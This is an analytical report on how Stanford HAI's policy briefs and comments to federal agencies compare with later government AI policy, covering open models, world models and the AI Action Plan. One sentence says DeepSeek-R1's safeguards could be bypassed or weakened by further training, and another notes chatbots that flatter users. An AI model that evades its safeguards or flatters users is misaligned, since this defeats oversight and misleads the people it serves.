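NTIA's main recommendation was close to the brief's. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions on open models were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. In an appendix, it described how officials might respond if AI made it easier to build a weapon. They would consider who could now build one and how easily that person could get the materials, and might then restrict the materials instead of the model. Bommasani and colleagues had likewise said that the best place to intervene is often outside the model.

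The most serious problem with relying on marginal risk is timing. A developer can't withdraw a model after releasing its weights, but researchers do most of their testing on models that are already released. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after the dangerous model had been released. Its third condition makes this worse because, if officials compare each new model only with those already available, small increases in risk could each look acceptable and still add up to a large one. NTIA did warn that the existence of one unsafe model is no reason to release another.

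Kapoor and colleagues had already acknowledged that the framework can't determine whether a model should be released, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the downsides of withholding it. They also acknowledged that it misses dangers nobody has thought of yet. These are fair concessions, but they don't settle what matters most to a regulator, which is what to do while the evidence is missing. The 2023 brief leaned toward leaving open models alone. That position rests on a judgment the framework doesn't supply, about who should bear the burden of proof.

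Bommasani and colleagues later published a peer-reviewed article in *Science* with the same title as the brief. The article is dated October 11, 2024, according to AcaWiki, a wiki that summarizes research, so it came too late to affect NTIA's report. In its March 2025 response on the AI Action Plan, HAI cited both NTIA's report and the framework paper when advising the White House on open models.

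*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still uses the idea of marginal risk. It recommends comparing each open model with existing tools and closed models, but notes that most evaluations don't yet do this systematically. It also argues that a comparison at release is not enough, and proposes setting conditions in advance that would trigger a new evaluation. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical wherever users could get past its safeguards. Users could also weaken those safeguards further with more training.

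### World models and Fei-Fei Li's company

Wald did co-write the third paper, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), which HAI published on July 27. He and Zhang are listed as equal lead authors. The other seven authors include HAI's founding director Fei-Fei Li, Amy Zegart and Daniel Ho.

A world model is an AI system that builds a working representation of an environment and predicts how it will change when someone acts. During a wildfire, for example, a world model could combine forecasts about roads, hospitals and the power grid, letting a commander test an evacuation plan before ordering it. Zhang and colleagues divide these systems into renderers that produce images of a place, simulators that model how it behaves, and planners that choose what a machine should do there.

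They worry most that a simulated world can look realistic but be inaccurate. If a company trains a self-driving car in a simulation that understates how easily cars skid in rain, the car learns to drive too fast on wet roads. If the company tests the car in the same simulation, it passes, and the mistake shows up only on a real road. Rules about what an AI system may say or do won't catch this, because the fault is in the simulated world. The authors found no existing benchmark good enough to approve a world model for safety-critical uses.

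Similarly, a public agency buying a self-driving shuttle would need a simulator to test how the shuttle handles rare dangers, and the best simulator might belong to the company selling the shuttle. The agency could end up relying on the seller both to build the vehicle and to certify it.

The authors considered a rigid set of rules premature and made three groups of recommendations:

- **Infrastructure and incentives.** The government should fund shared data on how robots and vehicles act in the physical world, which nobody can copy from the internet. They want the National AI Research Resource to make this data an explicit goal.
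- **Safeguards that depend on use.** Requirements should get stricter as a system comes closer to controlling something in the real world. The National Institute of Standards and Technology should develop tests, outsiders should carry out evaluations, and machines should keep a record of what they perceived and did so that investigators can reconstruct accidents.
- **Public sector capacity.** Agencies should use their buying power to demand independent tests and the right to inspect a seller's simulator.

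Li, who is on partial leave from Stanford, has a direct financial interest in the subject as co-founder and chief executive of World Labs, which builds world models. The company raised $1 billion in February 2026 from investors including Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk, according to Techstrong's *From Words to Worlds* (2026).

Zhang and colleagues disclose Li's position at World Labs twice, in a footnote where the company first appears and in a disclaimer at the end. They also acknowledge that HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google. They state that no outside body sets HAI's research agenda and that they kept full control of the brief. The disclaimer does not mention that Nvidia has invested in World Labs.

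Li co-wrote the brief, and its three categories come from an essay she published on World Labs' blog that June, as a note in the brief acknowledges. The authors also use the company's product Marble as an example of a renderer. Some of their advice could help World Labs. Public data would be useful to a young company competing with Google, and basing safeguards on how people use a model would put more of the burden on its users than on its developer. Other advice could cost the company money, particularly independent testing and government access to sellers' simulators. The recommendations don't seem written to favor World Labs, but readers should know about the connection before weighing them.

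Readers of HAI's publicity might not learn of Li's connection to World Labs. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), an August interview with Li, Wald and Zegart, Li names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Tencent "and startups" as the companies pouring resources into the field. The article gives her HAI title but doesn't mention World Labs.

In the same article, HAI calls the brief the "first comprehensive examination" of how to govern world models. That is debatable, because *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, came out the same month. Wald had already been raising the subject. The Decoder's *Researchers warn US politics is repeating its ChatGPT mistake with world models* reported on a Politico feature in which he and other researchers warned that policymakers were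 falling behind.

The Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, has reproduced the brief's main points and linked to the full text.

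## Answers to White House and agency requests for advice

When HAI answers a federal request for information, its response is one of hundreds or thousands, so its influence is harder to trace than that of a brief.

### How a request works

Almost anyone may answer a White House or agency request for advice. In February 2025 OSTP asked for ideas for President Trump's AI Action Plan. In its Federal Register (2025) notice, it invited companies, universities, state, local and tribal governments and "any other interested parties" to respond by March 15.

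An agency that proposes a regulation must consider the comments it receives and respond to the significant ones. It has no such duty when it issues a request for information, so officials can study the answers, have someone summarize them or ignore them. When OSTP asked in November 2025 how to speed up American science, it promised only that responses would "inform the formulation of Executive branch efforts", according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

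Officials sometimes reuse answers. OSTP wrote in the Federal Register (2023) that it would draw on answers to several earlier requests when preparing a national AI strategy. Two years later NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, said it would consider the Action Plan responses again when rewriting the government's AI research plan.

Some evidence exists on how much comments matter, but it concerns regulations. In 2006 the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments with the rules that followed. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. A university institute would be in the less successful group, and an RFI gives it even less leverage. NITRD published 10,068 responses to the Action Plan request, but their effect is harder to study this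 way because the public never saw a draft of the plan to compare with the final version.

Answering is still worthwhile for HAI because it takes little work. Its staff mostly restate research Stanford has already done, and more than half of the 24 footnotes in its Action Plan response cite work by HAI and its Stanford partners. Universities also have their own interests to defend, especially federal research money.

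### Biometrics and the AI Bill of Rights

In October 2021 OSTP asked about biometric technologies, which use data such as faces, fingerprints, voices and gait to identify people or draw conclusions about them. Michele Elam, an English professor, and Rob Reich led HAI's answer, *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2022). They thanked Wald for his contribution but did not list him as an author. The paper addressed AI more broadly because OSTP's leaders had just called for a bill of rights for the age of AI. It proposed six principles: democratic values, fairness, transparency, a role for civil society, accountability and public education.

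Elam and Reich wanted more than a general promise not to discriminate. They wanted developers to decide what they meant by fairness at the start, with help from experts in the field where people would use the tool. Their discussion of COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, shows why. COMPAS was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but among people who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants as riskier. Its developers called it fair because a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for everyone. Both definitions of fairness are reasonable, and a designer may be unable to satisfy both.

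The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. Its five principles are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The principles on discrimination and explanation closely match HAI's advice. Like Elam and Reich, OSTP also wanted independent evaluation and consultation with affected communities. The blueprint has no principle on public education, and HAI had no separate principles on privacy or human alternatives.

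The two documents differ more in how much they would make mandatory. Elam and Reich wanted the government to give outside auditors access to companies' data and source code, and to make companies explain automated decisions. OSTP's Blueprint is non-binding and is not government policy.

There is little reason to think HAI's letter shaped it. OSTP lists HAI among 130 respondents, but not among the organizations it met. It also asked the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research center, to summarize more than 1,000 pages of submissions. In the resulting *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP's Request for Information*, Olszewski, Van Pay and colleagues (2022) did not name who had said what, to avoid seeming to favor anyone. They found that numerous respondents from all sides wanted to avoid bias and give people control over their data. An official who relied on the summary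 could have agreed with HAI without knowing it had responded.

The Blueprint may have had little effect. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, searched public records from 15 federal departments and found that only five departments mentioned it. Twelve had taken steps that fitted its principles, but they had often started before the Blueprint came out or for other reasons.

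### The research plan and the rules for agencies

Wald co-wrote HAI's next response, in March 2022, with Daniel Ho, Jennifer King and Daniel Zhang. OSTP was updating the national plan that sets priorities for federal AI research and development. The plan had eight strategies, and Stanford HAI's *Recommendations on Updating the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2022) has eight recommendations that roughly follow them. Wald and his co-authors wanted more money for non-defense research, wider access to government data, and immigration policies that would attract technical talent. They also wanted evaluators to test AI models in the exact setting where people would use them, since a model can do well on a general test and fail in a particular office or hospital.

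The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) covers many of these subjects, with sections on public datasets, testing, attracting the world's best talent and strengthening the federal AI workforce. But HAI had organized its advice around the eight existing strategies, and the council kept all eight because it judged them still valid, so the two were bound to overlap. The council's one new strategy, on international collaboration, was not among HAI's eight recommendations and is closer to the multilateral research institute that Wald proposed in a separate white paper that year.

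HAI also published comments on how agencies should use AI in their own work. In November 2023, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and colleagues responded to draft rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Stanford HAI (2025) later cited their comments when it urged agencies to train their own staff and borrow experts from universities. OMB's final rules, issued in March 2024, encouraged agencies to hire and train people with AI skills. This is weak evidence that the comments influenced the rules, because President Biden had ordered a push for AI talent a month before Cuéllar and colleagues wrote.

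### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The March 2025 response can be checked more closely against White House policy, because HAI made ten fairly specific recommendations and the White House published its plan four months later. Stanford HAI's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information* (2025) lists seven authors: Caroline Meinhardt and Zhang of the policy staff, Rishi Bommasani, King, Wald, Percy Liang (the director of CRFM) and Ho.

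They began by arguing against restrictions on open models. They said restrictions would isolate American developers and lead other countries to depend on Chinese models, without stopping China, whose companies were already releasing powerful open models of their own. They also opposed rigid liability rules for developers of open models, and preferred research on safer ways to share them.

They asked for steady federal funding for science and a fully funded NAIRR. As in the 2021 white paper, they argued that companies favor quick returns, while academic research had produced advances such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the early internet.

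Their advice on regulation addressed the lack of reliable information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. They proposed three fairly cheap remedies. Developers would have to disclose more about their business practices, the resources they use to build models, and the models' risks. A reporting system would collect cases of harmful AI behavior, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical products. A "safe harbor" would protect outside researchers who test models in good faith, including from criminal charges.

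Finally, they wanted agencies to have the people and money to carry out the plan. They asked the White House to keep the chief AI officers agencies had appointed under Biden and give them duties beyond checking compliance. They also wanted federal officials to work with the states, where legislators had introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2024.

The table compares these recommendations with the Action Plan of July 2025.

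| HAI's recommendation | What the White House proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protect access to open models and avoid broad restrictions | Encourage open models and leave release decisions to developers | Match |
| Sustain federal funding for basic research | Prioritize AI research and AI-enabled science, without an overall funding commitment | Partial match |
| Establish and fully fund the NAIRR | Build a "lean and sustainable" operations capability | Partial match |
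| Require developers to be more transparent | No general disclosure requirement | No match |
| Set up reporting of harmful AI behavior | Improve responses to AI security incidents and share information on vulnerabilities | Partial match |
| Protect outside researchers who test models | No safe harbor | No match |
| Keep chief AI officers and broaden their role | Make their council the main forum for coordinating AI adoption | Partial match |
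| Give agencies money, staff and computing | New evaluation work and testbeds, without a budget | Partial match |
| Train civil servants and bring in academics | Train staff and move specialists between agencies | Partial match |
| Work with states on AI governance | Weigh a state's AI rules when awarding federal funds | No match |

The one full match is weak evidence of HAI's influence, since many others asked for the same thing. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, asked for support for open-source AI and for a formal NAIRR. Hugging Face, which had a commercial interest because it distributes open models, also argued for open models and open science in its *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sent comments, according to Just Security.

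HAI's more unusual advice fared worse with the White House, which left out both the safe harbor and the transparency rules. The safe harbor came directly from research by CRFM and others, so its adoption would have been good evidence of HAI's influence. Adoption of the transparency rules, which drew on CRFM's index of how much developers disclose, would have been weaker evidence. The White House also did nearly the opposite of what HAI advised on the states, telling agencies to limit funding where a state's AI rules might make the money less effective.

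In April 2025, OMB replaced Biden's rules on agencies' use of AI but kept the chief AI officers, as HAI had recommended less than three weeks earlier. Trump had ordered the revision in January, so HAI's letter probably arrived late in the drafting.

The day after the plan came out, Stanford HAI published an analysis, *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025), in which Meinhardt, Zhang and three colleagues described an administration that favored "market-driven growth and light governance". That fits the table fairly well, since the White House was more receptive to HAI's advice on research than to its advice on requirements for companies.

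### Team science

HAI answered OSTP's science request on December 26, 2025, with Wald, Ho and Bommasani among the signatories. Their main proposal was "team science", in which scientists, computer scientists and software engineers work side by side (Stanford HAI, 2025). A professor with a few students can no longer do much of the most ambitious AI research, because it needs large computers, a lot of data and skilled engineers. In a team, a biologist could work with engineers who know how to build and run a large model.

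The teams would belong to a consortium of universities, government and companies that shared computers, data, staff and openly available models. They would work in dedicated labs modeled on national laboratories such as SLAC, which Stanford runs. HAI called the NAIRR an essential first step, but computing time alone does not give a research group engineers. The authors also hoped the labs would keep more AI researchers in universities. Their other recommendation was to require recipients of any federal funding for AI development to release their software and datasets.

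To show how far universities had fallen behind, they noted that industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier. Their figure of $150.8 billion for private AI investment in the United States in 2024 looks wrong, because they cited HAI's own best-known publication, the AI Index, which gives $109.1 billion. The mistake doesn't affect the argument much.

A bigger weakness is that the proposal leaves out how much the labs would cost, who would control them and how the partners would divide the results. Companies would have to share models and staff that give them an advantage over competitors. HAI argues that everyone benefits from a stronger supply of trained researchers, but a company can hire those researchers whether or not it joins.

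A month before HAI made this suggestion, Trump had launched a similar effort, the Genesis Mission, which directed the Energy Department to combine national laboratories' computers and data with AI models for scientific research, in partnership with companies and universities. The AAU, an association of leading research universities, also asked OSTP for closer ties with industry and continued support for AI-enabled science. OSTP received more than 12,000 comments in all, according to McKenzie's *Science Community Weighs in on Federal Plans to Accelerate US Innovation* (2026). Many scientific societies and research institutions asked for more stable funding and less regulation.

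On July 21, 2026, OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, published the White House's *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), a plan for reorganizing American research. The administration issued a budget memorandum with it and gave agencies 90 days to submit plans for carrying it out, according to the University of Washington (2026). ASME's *OSTP Report Outlines New Vision for the U.S. Research Enterprise* says agencies will base new guidance on the report, including guidance on new ways of funding research. That could make room for team science. But new funding models are a broad goal, and the Genesis Mission is already under way, so even a program of AI research teams would be weak evidence of HAI's influence. A program that combined dedicated labs, engineers working alongside scientists, and shared open models, as HAI proposed, would be stronger evidence.

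### Responses on health and to California

HAI's other recent responses cover narrower subjects, and Wald signed none of them. In December 2025 scholars from HAI, the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon advised the FDA on chatbots that people use as therapists. Stanford HAI's *Response to FDA's Request for Comment on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) calls for tests that draw on clinicians' expertise and for a trusted outside evaluator. Developers would have to give evaluators technical access to the same models the public uses and say which products they intend for therapy. The response also recommends designs that make chatbots less likely to flatter users or encourage one-sided emotional attachments.

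A larger Stanford group, including Michelle Mello, answered a second request from the FDA (2026), about medical devices that use generative AI. HAI published that response on October 19, 2026, the day of the deadline, so it is too early to look for results.

In September 2026 Reich and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, advised California on how to implement its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, according to Stanford HAI's *Regulation, Policy, Governance*. The act includes the kind of requirement that the White House left out of its plan. HAI may now have a better chance of advancing this part of its agenda in the states than in Washington.

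### From Biden to Trump

HAI has asked both administrations for much the same things, though its reasons have changed more. It has requested public research funding, computing and data for academics, more technical expertise in government, and ways for outsiders to check AI systems.

In 2022 Elam and Reich wrote at length about racial bias, surveillance and people AI systems might harm. They suggested updating antitrust and civil rights rules to push companies toward protecting individual rights. The March 2025 response does not mention discrimination, bias or civil rights. It discusses competition with China and safeguards that would not stifle innovation, and notes that the executive actions on AI that had been tracked began under the first Trump administration.

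Some of that difference comes from what was asked and who answered. OSTP had asked Elam and Reich about biometrics, where discrimination is a central problem, and neither of them signed the 2025 response. The March 2022 response on the research plan is a fairer comparison, because Wald, Ho, King and Zhang worked on both that and the 2025 response. In 2022 they asked for research on AI's ethical and social effects and for changes to immigration policy. Neither request appears in the 2025 response, though both responses discuss the need for technical talent. HAI was still interested in talent, and in September 2026 it published a paper on whether America can still attract and keep scientists and engineers. The most likely explanation is that the authors left out requests they expected the Trump administration to reject.

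HAI's advice also became more favorable to business. In 2022 HAI warned against admitting small companies to the NAIRR at launch, but by March 2025 it listed start-ups, along with universities and governments, among those the NAIRR would help.
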